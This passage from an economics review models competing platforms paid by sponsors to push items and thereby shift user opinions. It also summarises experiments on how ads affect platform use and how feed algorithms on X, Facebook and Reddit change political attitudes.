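Both types of user like their favourite item with probability h and the other item with probability l, where h is greater than l. The two probabilities add up to more than 1, so both types are easy to please. A sponsor pays platform 1 to promote item 1, and another pays platform 2 to promote item 2. Each platform's payoff is

w × (share of users who prefer its sponsor's item) + (1 − w) × (its share of visits).

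The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the platforms care only about opinions, as in the previous section. At w = 0 they care only about popularity, and both show favourites.

Neither platform has any reason to show its sponsor's existing supporters anything except their favourite, since the other item would reduce both the number of supporters and the platform's share of visits. Each platform therefore only has to decide how often to show its sponsor's item to users who prefer the other one. Platform 1 shows item 1 to a type 2 user with probability r, and platform 2 makes the same kind of choice for type 1 users.

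### The threshold

Type 2 users dislike what platform 2 shows them with probability 1 − h. They dislike what platform 1 shows them with probability (1 − h) + (h − l)r, which rises as platform 1 pushes more. The audience formula then gives platform 1 a share (1 − u)/2 of their visits, where

u = (h − l)r / (2(1 − h) + (h − l)r).

If platform 1 never pushes, u is zero and type 2 users divide their visits evenly. The corresponding quantity for platform 2's pushing is v, and platform 1 gets (1 + v)/2 of the visits by type 1 users.

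A type 2 visit helps item 1 if the user dislikes item 2 or likes item 1. With the audience shares above, the chance of this is (1 − h)(1 + κu), where

κ = (h + l − 1)/(h − l).

The chance that a type 1 visit helps item 2 is (1 − h)(1 + κv). Opinions settle when the two flows balance, so the long-run share of users who prefer item 1 is

opinion share = (1 + κu)/(2 + κu + κv).

Platform 1's share of all visits is the average of its shares among the two types, weighted by their size:

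audience share = (2 + (κ − 1)u + (κ + 1)v)/(2(2 + κu + κv)).

A small increase in u raises the opinion share at the rate κ(1 + κv)/(2 + κu + κv)². It lowers the audience share at the same rate without the leading κ. So platform 1 gives up one percentage point of visits for every κ points of opinion it gains, however much its rival pushes. Pushing pays if wκ is greater than 1 − w, which means that w must be above

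w* = 1/(1 + κ) = (h − l)/(2h − 1).

Below this threshold, each platform does best by showing favourites to everyone, and above it, by pushing its sponsor's item on everyone. Partial pushing is never better than both extremes, and at exactly w* a platform is indifferent. The threshold does not depend on v, so neither platform has to guess what the other will do, and the game has a single equilibrium except at the threshold.

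When both types are hard to please, with h + l below 1, there is a similar threshold for showing the sponsor's supporters the rival item. It equals (h − l)/(1 − 2l), which is about 0.67 when h = 0.6 and l = 0.2, as in one of Nadkarni and colleagues' simulations.

### One platform pushing, and both

Take h = 0.9 and l = 0.7, the values that Nadkarni and colleagues used to test learning on a single platform. Then κ is 3 and w* is 0.25. The long-run results are:

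| Who pushes | Users who prefer item 1 | Platform 1's share of visits | Platform 1's visits that come from type 1 users | Visits that end in a like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Only platform 1 | 71% | 43% | 83% | 89% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 75% | 85% |

With w = 0.5, platform 1 gets a payoff of 0.50 if neither platform pushes and 0.57 if it alone pushes. If only platform 2 pushes, platform 1's payoff falls to 0.43, and it can get back to 0.50 by pushing too. With w = 0.1, pushing alone would lower its payoff from 0.50 to 0.46, so it shows favourites.

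The rival payments cancel out because both parts of the payoff are shares. One platform gains supporters or visits only when the other loses them, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. When both push, each ends up with the payoff it started with. They could agree to stop without lowering either's payoff, but above the threshold each would gain by breaking the agreement.

When both platforms push, users lose five likes per hundred visits and the two audiences become more one-sided. Opinions also become less stable, though the population as a whole stays evenly split. One visit in four works against the user's current type, compared with one in ten when neither platform pushes. Under constant influence, each of those visits changes a user's preference, so preferences change two and a half times as often.

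The loss to users is small because most of them avoid the platform that pushes the item they like less. Type 1 users make only a quarter of their visits to platform 2, and type 2 users only a quarter of theirs to platform 1.

### What the weight means in money

The threshold w* is very sensitive to how much people like the sponsor's item, l. If users like their favourite item nine times in ten, w* falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as l rises from 0.1 to 0.9. At l = 0.2, w* is 0.875.

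In that case, a platform that pushes alone raises the share of users who prefer its sponsor's item from 50% to only 53%, while its share of visits falls from 50% to 32%. If both platforms push, 82% of visits end in a like, and 89% of each platform's visits come from its own sponsor's supporters. Only platforms that value opinions very highly compared with visits would still push.

A weight of 0.875 does not mean that 87.5% of the platform's revenue has to come from sponsors. It is a comparison of two prices. If one percentage point of opinion is worth P to the platform, and one point of visits is worth V, then w = P/(P + V), and the platform should push when

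P/V > (h − l)/(h + l − 1).

At l = 0.7 the right-hand side is one third, and at l = 0.2 it is 7.

An average user was worth roughly $16.50 a quarter to Meta, based on its accounts. If a platform loses that much when one user's visits all go to its rival, its sponsor must pay more than $5.50 a quarter for each additional supporter at l = 0.7, and more than about $115 at l = 0.2. A coffee company might pay $5.50 a quarter for a loyal customer but probably wouldn't pay $115. A campaign in a close election, or an owner who cares a great deal about a cause, might pay the higher price.

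### If the sponsor pays per display

Sponsors rarely pay according to what people believe. Suppose instead that the sponsor pays platform 1 each time it shows item 1, even to people who already prefer it, and that platform 2 has the same arrangement for item 2. Each visit also earns ordinary revenue from other sources. With h = 0.9 and l = 0.7, a platform whose rival shows users their favourites should push its sponsored item if the payment per display is more than 40% of the ordinary revenue per visit. If the rival is already pushing, the threshold falls to 25%.

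The difference arises because the rival's pushing leads more users to prefer the rival's item. A platform that shows users their favourites earns nothing from its sponsor when those users visit, so it has more to gain from pushing.

Between 25% and 40%, either outcome can last, because neither platform gains by switching alone, whether both show favourites or both push. At 30%, each platform earns about 13% more when both push than when neither does, because paid displays double from half of all visits to every visit. Sponsors then pay twice as much, but opinions are still split evenly.

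So the form of the contract changes who loses when both platforms push. When sponsors pay for supporters, they pay the same total whether both platforms push or neither does. When they pay for displays, they spend twice as much on campaigns that cancel each other out, and the platforms have no reason to agree to stop.

At l = 0.2, the two thresholds are 280% and 233%, so each paid display would have to bring in more than twice the ordinary revenue from a visit.

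### How readily users leave

The threshold also depends on how users choose between platforms. Some may have little choice, for example because only one grocery app delivers to their street or because all their friends use the same network. If nobody can switch, and each platform always gets half the visits from each type, a platform loses no visits by pushing, so both platforms push at any w above zero.

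The table compares four assumptions about users' choices, with h = 0.9 throughout:

| How users choose | w* if l = 0.7 | w* if l = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They have no choice on any visit | 0 | 0 |
| They have no choice on half their visits | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| They follow Nadkarni and colleagues' rule | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| They always go to the platform that suits them better | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, users split their visits evenly between the platforms when they have no choice, and only their other visits affect the platforms' popularity scores. The last row uses the long-run behaviour in Dean and colleagues' model. Pushing is then not worthwhile at any weight below 1. If only platform 1 pushed, all type 2 users would go to platform 2 and never see item 1 on platform 1. Platform 1's share of visits would fall from 50% to 25%, and it would convert nobody.

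Being able to leave matters most to users who strongly dislike the sponsor's item. If both platforms push and nobody can switch, 55% of visits end in a like at l = 0.2, compared with 82% under Nadkarni and colleagues' rule. At l = 0.7, the figures are 80% and 85%.

More competition does not always have this protective effect. *Search diversion and platform competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2014) studies platforms that earn money by steering consumers to products they weren't looking for, though this loses them some traffic. Competing platforms steer less than a monopoly would when competition is intense, but more when it is mild. In the weighted game, mild competition cannot increase pushing, because a monopoly keeps every visit and so already pushes whenever opinions have any value to it. A real monopoly has some reason for restraint even without a rival, because it can annoy people enough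 that they stay away.

The figures for w* are based on long-run averages, but opinions and habits may change at different speeds. Suppose platform 1 starts pushing alone at l = 0.7. If opinions change much faster than habits, the share of users who prefer item 1 first rises towards 80% while the platform keeps half the visits. As type 2 users gradually leave, these shares fall to 71% and 43%. A platform that cared mainly about the next few months would therefore start pushing at a weight much lower than 0.25.

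If habits change faster, platform 1's share of visits drops to about 38% before opinions have moved much, then recovers to 43% as more people come to prefer item 1. An impatient platform would avoid that early loss. Under decreasing influence, where opinions harden over time, the recovery could take a very long time.

### When the payments do not cancel

The even split of opinions depends on the platforms having the same weight. Suppose platform 1's owner has a cause and sets w at 0.5, while platform 2 earns most of its money from advertising and has a w of 0.1. At l = 0.7, platform 1 pushes and platform 2 doesn't, so 71% of users end up preferring item 1. Both platforms do better than they would with an even split, with payoffs of 0.57 for platform 1 and 0.54 for platform 2, because each gives up something that matters less to it than to its rival. An ad-funded rival therefore has no reason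 to counter the owner's campaign, and may benefit from the extra visitors.

Tastes can also favour one side. In the previous section's example with like probabilities (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8), type 2 users like item 1 60% of the time, while type 1 users like item 2 only 50% of the time. It is therefore easier to push item 1. If both platforms use the same w, the equilibria are:

| Weight w | Who pushes | Users who prefer item 1 |
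| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.38 | Neither | 40% |
| 0.38 to 0.47 | Only platform 1 | 53% |
| Above 0.47 | Both | 47% |

Even when both platforms push, the share of users who prefer item 1 is seven percentage points higher than when neither does. The sponsor of item 1, which has broader appeal, therefore gains from paying, while its competitor pays only to keep the increase from being larger.

People may also learn less when they know that opposing sides are trying to influence what they read. *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2025) models two opposed sponsors who can secretly take over news stories. Readers know this happens but can't tell which stories are affected, so they discount any story that strongly favours one side.

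In a simplified example, an honest report supports a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A reader who starts out undecided should become 80% confident in the claim after a favourable report. Now suppose two opposing sponsors each control a quarter of all reports and always publish what suits them. The reader should become only 65% confident after a favourable report, and remain 35% confident instead of 20% after an unfavourable one. Readers learn less from each report than they would without the sponsors, even though the sponsors are equally strong.

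In Alonso and Padró i Miquel's model, one sponsor's effort can also discourage the other's. If readers expect the left to control an outlet, its left-wing stories do little to change their minds, so the right has less reason to fight for control of it. In the weighted game, whether a platform gains from pushing does not depend on whether its rival pushes, because Nadkarni and colleagues' users respond to an item the same way whether or not they suspect somebody paid for it.

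Readers in Alonso and Padró i Miquel's model also sort themselves into sympathetic outlets. A right-leaning reader learns little from another right-wing story, and only a credible left-wing one would change her mind. She is more likely to believe such a story in an outlet that the left doesn't control. A one-sided audience can therefore form even among people looking for reasons to change their minds, whereas in the weighted game it forms because people avoid items they dislike.

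Rival campaigns may even push people further apart. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (2025) proves that a game between several manipulators has a single equilibrium. In tests on data from Reddit, Twitter and political blogs, competition between the manipulators often increased disagreement.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* describes a closer parallel to the symmetric game. Every platform exaggerates how well its items suit the user and, as in that game, the platforms' efforts cancel and users lose. The paper also tests a defence in which software acting for the user records how far each platform's past claims exceeded what the user got, and discounts new claims accordingly. In an artificial market, this eventually left users better off on average than if they had stayed with their original platform. In a market based on Amazon data, it helped correct the exaggeration,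 but users still did worse than if they had stayed. Each user checks only the items she consumes, so the experience she may need before the defence helps her grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

### Milder messages

A platform in the weighted game has only two items to choose from, so it must show a type 2 user either its sponsor's item or his favourite. *Competition of Influencers* (Galante, Garetto and Leonardi, 2024) studies a game in which a partial concession is possible.

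Two influencers post on a social network where opinions run from 0 to 1, and one wants everybody at 0 while the other wants everybody at 1. After seeing a post, a user moves to a weighted average of his original view, his current opinion and the position of the post. In the basic version, the network shows him only posts within a certain distance of his current opinion. If he sees nothing, he drifts back towards his original view.

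Galante and colleagues first consider an influencer with no rival. Unlike in the urn model, choosing the option that moves average opinion most at each step is not always the best plan. When users form two distant groups, the influencer does better by first bringing the groups together and then moving both towards her target. In one simulation, this meant temporarily drawing her existing supporters away from that target.

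With two influencers, each decides how many of her posts to make slightly milder before switching to her real position. Suppose half of the users start at 0.25 and half at 0.75, and the network shows users posts up to 0.7 away from their own opinion. A post at 1 reaches only the second group, while a slightly milder one reaches both. Galante and colleagues worked out the equilibria when each influencer makes five posts. Both influencers make the same number of posts milder, from one to all five, and that number is higher when users are harder to influence. If posts at both extremes could reach every user from the start, neither influencer would moderate her posts.

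When one group starts at 0.15 instead of 0.25, the influencer who wants everybody at 1 is at a disadvantage, and she tends to keep her message mild for longer than her rival does. For some populations, no pair of fixed plans is an equilibrium, because at least one influencer would always want to change hers.

These influencers receive no separate reward for popularity. They moderate their posts only because they can't persuade people who never see them. In the weighted game, showing a type 2 user his favourite keeps him coming back but doesn't make item 1 more attractive, whereas a mild post still draws a distant user in the intended direction. A real platform has a large catalogue and can do something similar to the mild post. For example, a grocery app could offer a brand 2 drinker a new blend that tastes much like brand 2 but comes from the maker of brand 1. Such options could let a platform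 shape opinions at weights below w* and lose fewer visits.

Galante and colleagues also let popularity affect how many people see each influencer's posts. In a population that leaned towards 0, opinions ended up with two peaks when popularity changed slowly, but the influencer at 0 attracted almost everyone when it changed quickly. The weighted game has no such runaway effect, because each dislike gives the other platform a point.

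### Changing tastes and leaving altogether

The threshold w* is calculated with l held constant, however often the platform pushes the sponsor's item. If repetition makes people tired of the item, l falls and w* rises. At h = 0.9, a drop in l from 0.7 to 0.5 doubles w* from 0.25 to 0.50. A platform with a weight of 0.4 would then start pushing the item when doing so was worthwhile, and would continue after it no longer was, unless the platform kept measuring how users responded.

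The model also assumes that every disappointed user goes to the other platform. In reality, some will use neither. Suppose that each dislike leads the user to skip one visit. With h = 0.9 and l = 0.7, total visits would be about 4% lower if both platforms pushed than if neither did. At w = 0.5, each platform would still gain by pushing while its rival showed favourites, but both would now be worse off if both pushed than if neither did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and the platforms would have their own reason to want an agreement not to push.

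## What advertising costs a platform in use

In the weighted game, whether a platform gains from pushing an opinion depends on how much use it loses when it shows people something they would rather not see. The closest measurements come from studies of ordinary advertising, mostly on Facebook, in which researchers hid ads from some users and compared how long people stayed with and without ads.

### Ad load as a price

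About one item in eight in Facebook's feed is an ad, a share known as the ad load. Elasticity measures how strongly users react to ad load. It is the percentage change in the time they spend divided by the percentage change in ad load. At an elasticity of −0.1, a platform that raises its ad load by 10% loses 1% of its users' time and, if the price of each ad stays the same, earns about 9% more. At −1, it would lose 10% of their time and earn no more.

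Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated the elasticity with a browser extension that could change the ads on a user's screen. They used Facebook ads to recruit 1,810 American adults in the second half of 2024. For six weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. It then changed the ads according to which of four random groups each person was in:

| Group | Users | What the extension did |
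| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide | 413 | Removed nearly all ads and moved the next posts up |
| Hide control | 414 | Changed nothing |
| Replace | 538 | Swapped each user's ads for ads that Facebook had chosen for other people |
| Replace control | 445 | Ran the same swap, but put the user's own ad back |

The Replace group needs its own control because the swap disables comments on ads, which could itself affect how people behave. The main comparison covers six weeks, but the extension kept running for about 19.

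Hiding ads cut users' ad load by 82%. Their time on Facebook rose by only 6%, or around 40 seconds a day, and they saw 9% more posts and comments. The rise in time was not statistically significant in the preregistered analysis, because a few very heavy users made the averages noisy. It was significant in two further analyses that gave extreme values less weight. The estimated elasticity of time spent with respect to ad load is −0.07 in the preregistered analysis and −0.16 in one of the others. The effect on overall engagement stayed about as small over the full 19 weeks.

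The extra time on Facebook did not come at the expense of rivals. Time on X, Reddit and YouTube didn't change significantly.

The extension worked only on desktop computers. Everyone in the study had joined by responding to a Facebook ad, so they may mind ads less than most people do.

### Nine years without ads

A much larger experiment avoids both problems. Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users, on phones as well as computers, for as long as they have their accounts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) found that people who see ads spend 9.4% less time on Facebook. Since one group sees the normal ad load and the other sees almost none, this corresponds to an elasticity of roughly −0.094. Facebook loses this time but earns nearly all of its revenue from ads.

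Ads don't seem to make many people quit Facebook. Among the 53,083 users who answered a survey in 2022, the typical account was more than 11 years old in both the group with ads and the group without, and very slightly older in the group with ads.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each person in a survey between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month. From the answers, they estimated that the median user would want $31.04 to leave if Facebook had ads and $31.95 if it didn't. The difference is not statistically significant, but within the margin of error, ads could lower the value of Facebook by up to about $3 a month. That is small compared with $31 and well below the $16.10 a month that Facebook was earning from the average user in the United States and Canada, but it is close to the $3.18 it was earning from the average user worldwide. So the results don't rule out that, for some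 users, ads lower the value of Facebook by a good part of what Facebook earns from those ads.

Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The answers were also partly hypothetical. The team emailed real offers to 381 of the people who had said yes, and only 113 of them completed the month.

Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, also found that users of Facebook and Instagram react little to ad load. This evidence is only partly independent, because one of the two studies they analysed is the same nine-year experiment.

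Users of other services may react more strongly to ads than Facebook users do, especially over time. In a 21-month experiment on the internet radio service Pandora, people listened less the more ads they heard, and some switched to paid subscriptions. The effect was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have suggested. On Facebook, the response is about the same size after six weeks as over nine years. Pandora listeners may react more strongly partly because they can't scroll past an audio ad.

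The evidence from search and shopping is more mixed. In the app store that Rashid and Yoganarasimhan studied, showing six times as many ads reduced installs by at most 5%. That is a small response, but a lost install might matter more to an app store that earns commissions than a lost minute does to Facebook.

### Badly matched ads and altered feeds

Users in the Replace group saw as many ads as before, but the ads suited them less well. Clicks on ads fell within the first six weeks, while time on Facebook didn't clearly change. Over 19 weeks, however, they spent 13% less time there, or 1.7 minutes less a day, and the fall was clearest among heavy users. The exact figure is uncertain, and when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues calculated the margin of error more cautiously, the fall remained significant only in an analysis that gave extreme values less weight.

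Replacing ads reduces the time users spend on the platform by more than removing ads increases it, which suggests that ads are not only a nuisance. Well-matched ads may be useful enough to offset most of the annoyance, unlike badly matched ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people gradually lower their opinion of the whole platform as they see irrelevant ads, which would explain the delay.

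Pushing a sponsor's item is more like the Replace treatment than like a higher ad load, because the platform shows people something that suits them less. If revenue fell in proportion to time spent, a 13% drop would cost Meta about $2.15 of the roughly $16.50 it earns per user per quarter. But the extension replaced many of the ads in each feed, so one sponsor's unwanted item would presumably cost much less.

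The Replace group didn't clearly shift to rivals either. But that comparison covers only the first six weeks, before time on Facebook had clearly fallen, so it is hard to say where the lost time went later. It could have gone to other platforms, as in the weighted game, or to offline activities.

Even in this group, people still saw the posts that Facebook would normally have shown them, which would not be the case under a sponsored ranking. *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) describes an experiment that used the same kind of extension to change what people saw, by hiding toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube. Time on Facebook fell by about 10%, and users moved some of their time to sites that the extension did not affect.

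Removing some posts changed people's use of Facebook at least as much as removing most ads, and in the opposite direction. Ad experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much audience a platform would lose by using a sponsored ranking. A campaign that spread angry posts might not reduce the audience at all, even if reading them left users worse off. A dull campaign that displaced the posts people came for could reduce it far more than the same number of ads would.

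### Who sees the most ads

A platform that can set a different ad load for each user should show more ads to people who react less. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model, leaving aside users who quit and the effect on their friends, the most profitable ad load is

ad load = 1 / (time sensitivity + price sensitivity).

Time sensitivity is the proportional fall in the time a user spends on the platform for each unit of extra ad load, and price sensitivity is the proportional fall in what advertisers pay per ad. A platform shows more ads to users with low time sensitivity because extra ads reduce their time less, just as shops charge higher prices to customers who are less likely to go elsewhere.

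The data from Facebook broadly fit this. Users predicted to be more sensitive had ad loads nearly 2 percentage points lower, against an average of about 13%. People with more Facebook friends also saw fewer ads, perhaps because their friends would use Facebook less if they left. About two thirds of the daily variation in ad load came from lasting differences between users, with similar figures for X and Reddit. Age was the best predictor of ad load, though it explained only a small part of the differences. These patterns don't prove that Facebook sets ad loads according to sensitivity, because advertisers may pay more to reach some groups.

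The formula also implies that, at the most profitable ad load, the elasticities of time and of ad prices, ignoring their minus signs, add up to 1. The estimates for time are only 0.07 to 0.16. If users react to extra ads as they do to missing ones, lost time explains at most about a sixth of why Facebook doesn't show more ads. The rest would have to come from falling ad prices or from factors the formula leaves out, such as the risk that people quit for good.

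Charging users instead of showing them ads would probably lose more of them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues simulated a paid version of Facebook and found that it earned about the same profit as the version with ads but left users worse off. If people could choose between the two, about 17% would pay. These results depend heavily on the assumption that people would pay only 5% as much to keep Facebook as they told the researchers they would want for giving it up.

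### Users who trust ads too much

A low elasticity could mean that ads do little harm, or that users think ads are more helpful than they are. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens if some users make this mistake.

Suppose a product suits half of all users. An ad makes it look good to 70% of the people it suits and to 30% of those it doesn't. Sophisticated users know these figures. If the product looks good to them, they conclude that it has a 70% chance of suiting them, and if it doesn't, a 30% chance. Half of them reach each estimate, so the average stays at 50%. In the model, they therefore buy as much in total as they would have without the ad, and the advertiser gains nothing from showing it to them.

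Naive users believe that an ad never makes an unsuitable product look good. When a product looks good, they are certain that it suits them, and when it doesn't, their estimate of the chance that it suits them falls only to 23%. Their average estimate rises to about 62%, so they buy more. They also put up with more ads because they think they learn from them.

The platform can therefore earn advertising money only from naive users. When ads are misleading enough, it does best by offering naive users a free plan with so many ads that they are barely willing to stay, and selling everyone else a subscription. Ads become the better source of revenue precisely when they mislead more people.

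Sophisticated users lose too, even if they never see an ad, because the extra demand from naive users leads the seller to raise its price for everyone. The Facebook experiments can't detect this harm, because people with and without ads face the same prices. Asking naive users what Facebook is worth to them wouldn't reveal their mistake either.

Competition between platforms protects users only partly. With two platforms, subscription fees fall to zero and naive users see fewer ads than a monopoly would show them. But if each platform can choose how misleading its ads are, it still chooses the most misleading kind, because this raises sales and makes naive users more willing to watch. Experience may protect users more. In one version of the model, naive users become sophisticated after a disappointing purchase, so a platform that shows too many ads gradually loses the naive users who are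 its best customers.

The model suggests that a sponsor with a message faces a weaker trade-off than in the weighted game, where pushing the message drives away the users the sponsor wants to convert. In the model, the people whom ads influence most also mind them least, so a platform can persuade them without losing them.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a large enough flat tax on advertising revenue makes users better off on the whole. A small tax might change nothing, because it takes the same share of revenue at every ad load, so a plan that earns money only from ads still earns the most at the same ad load as before. The tax has to be high enough to make subscriptions more profitable than ads. Acemoglu and colleagues also design a more precise policy, which taxes only the ad load above a set level and adds subsidies to keep product prices and subscription fees down, but it would be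 harder to run.

### Advertising and the quality of content

Ads can also affect how much a platform spends on its content. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, show why a platform that sells both ads and subscriptions may invest less when each minute of attention earns more.

A hypothetical news site has 100 readers. Forty would pay up to $10 a month, and the other sixty would read it only if it were free. If the site sells only subscriptions, it can earn $400 a month. If better reporting made the site worth $12 a month to those forty, it could earn $480.

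The site could also offer a free version with ads, which the forty would value at $6 less than the paid version. They would then pay at most $6 to avoid the ads, so subscriptions would bring in $240. If ads earned $1 per free reader, the total would be $300 and the free version wouldn't be worth offering. If they earned $5, the total would be $540.

At $5, however, the more profitable ads remove the site's reason to improve its reporting. Better reporting also makes the free version worth $2 more, so subscribers still pay only $6 for the difference and the site earns nothing from the improvement.

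The effect is less extreme in the full model because the platform can reserve its best items for paying readers. It still invests less in quality when ads become more profitable. This result depends on readers valuing quality differently. Ichihashi and colleagues point out that an earlier model with identical consumers gave the opposite result for platforms that sell both ads and subscriptions.

On a social network, quality depends largely on who is posting. Zhang (2025), in *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (a different Zhang from the one on clinical trials), models two platforms in this position. Each platform's profit is its ad level times its share of users. A user's benefit from joining a platform is

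average quality of its posts + β × its share of users − its ad level.

β measures how much a user cares about the size of the network, and it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users. Users with a low β care more about quality and also write better posts. λ measures how much better their posts are, so when λ is high, losing these users does more damage to a platform's content.

The larger platform can keep its lead only if its ad level exceeds its rival's by no more than 1/8 − λ/2. This margin is 0.125 if everyone's posts are equally good (λ = 0), 0.075 if λ is 0.1 and 0.025 if λ is 0.2. A platform that depends heavily on its best contributors therefore has to show fewer ads to keep its lead.

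Zhang concludes that the larger platform sets its ads exactly at this limit and takes the whole market, while its rival shows none. The model's formulas don't support this. At the limit, the larger platform has three quarters of the users, and the rival could make a profit by showing a few ads to the rest. At λ = 0.1, for example, the rival could set an ad level of 0.02 and still have 15% of users.

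The limit doesn't depend on that conclusion. The larger platform has at least three quarters of the users just below the limit and loses them all just above it. Experiments that hide ads from a few people couldn't detect such a tipping point, because nearly everyone else on the network still sees the usual ads and has no new reason to leave.

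## How far feeds and paid messages move opinions

The ad experiments measured what a platform loses by showing people things they would rather not see, but not what a sponsor gains. Fewer experiments measured what people thought or chose afterwards, and most of those run on real platforms also recorded how much people used the platform.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the experiment covers switches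 in both directions.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
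| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the questions about policy and current news, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the population to the 55th percentile. It also raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions or engagement. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

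People who switched to the algorithm ended up with much the same answers as people who had used it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm has most of its influence early and that influence lasts. Gauthier and colleagues think it lasts because of the accounts people follow. New users of the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users went back to the chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

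Another possibility is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The result for switching on the algorithmic feed comes from only about 1,200 people.

If they are right about followed accounts, the null results of earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram are less reassuring than they seemed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) moved users of both platforms to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources for three months, without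 a measurable effect on polarization. Both experiments took something away from people already used to the algorithm, so they could not detect any influence that had built up earlier and persisted.

Leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) found that people who deactivated their accounts participated less in politics, mainly online. Deactivating Facebook also seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance.

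Nobody has shown that X set out to move anyone to the right. The experiment took place about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and earlier research found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. The slant was also modest. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and both feeds contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The feeds differed more obviously in popularity and news content. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and 11% came from news organisations, compared with 27% in the chronological feed.

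So this is evidence about ordinary ranking, in which opinions and use moved together. It doesn't show how much audience X lost because of the slant. Measuring that would require comparing the algorithm with an equally well-tuned one that had no slant, and a chronological feed is a much weaker baseline.

### Reranking feeds to change attitudes

Researchers have also rearranged feeds using browser extensions, which need no help from the platform. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic views or hostility to the other party. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved such posts down some users' feeds and added them to others'.

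People whose feeds had 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group's rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw 23% more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and both effects could be close to zero. The increase took only about 11 added posts a day, for users who viewed 158 a day on average. Yet it seems to have moved feelings about as far as removing nearly all the hostile posts did. Three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

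In their first draft, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. But people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version published in *Science* in November 2025. Either way, the experiment is a poor test of whether users would leave, because the researchers had told participants to use X every day.

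Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test on Facebook, X and Reddit. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. The first alternative ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The second did the same and also ranked insulting posts lower. Of the other three, one replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, one replaced them with posts that contradicted party stereotypes, and one added news from 95 credible sources.

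On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it widens in two and a half years on the long-run trend in the United States. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes, and this effect was only just significant, so it could be due to chance. But the effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, and two earlier field experiments, including the one by Piccardi and colleagues, found shifts of one to two degrees.

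The effects on use were small and differed by platform. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. For comparison, hiding nearly all of Facebook's ads had added about 40 seconds a day. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume a platform's own ranking is the best for its business. If it isn't, the platform can shift attitudes without losing use, at least until it improves its ranking.

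Participants across the three platforms reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that got added news or posts that contradicted stereotypes. They still spent more time on X, whereas disappointed users in Nadkarni and colleagues' model immediately shift towards the rival.

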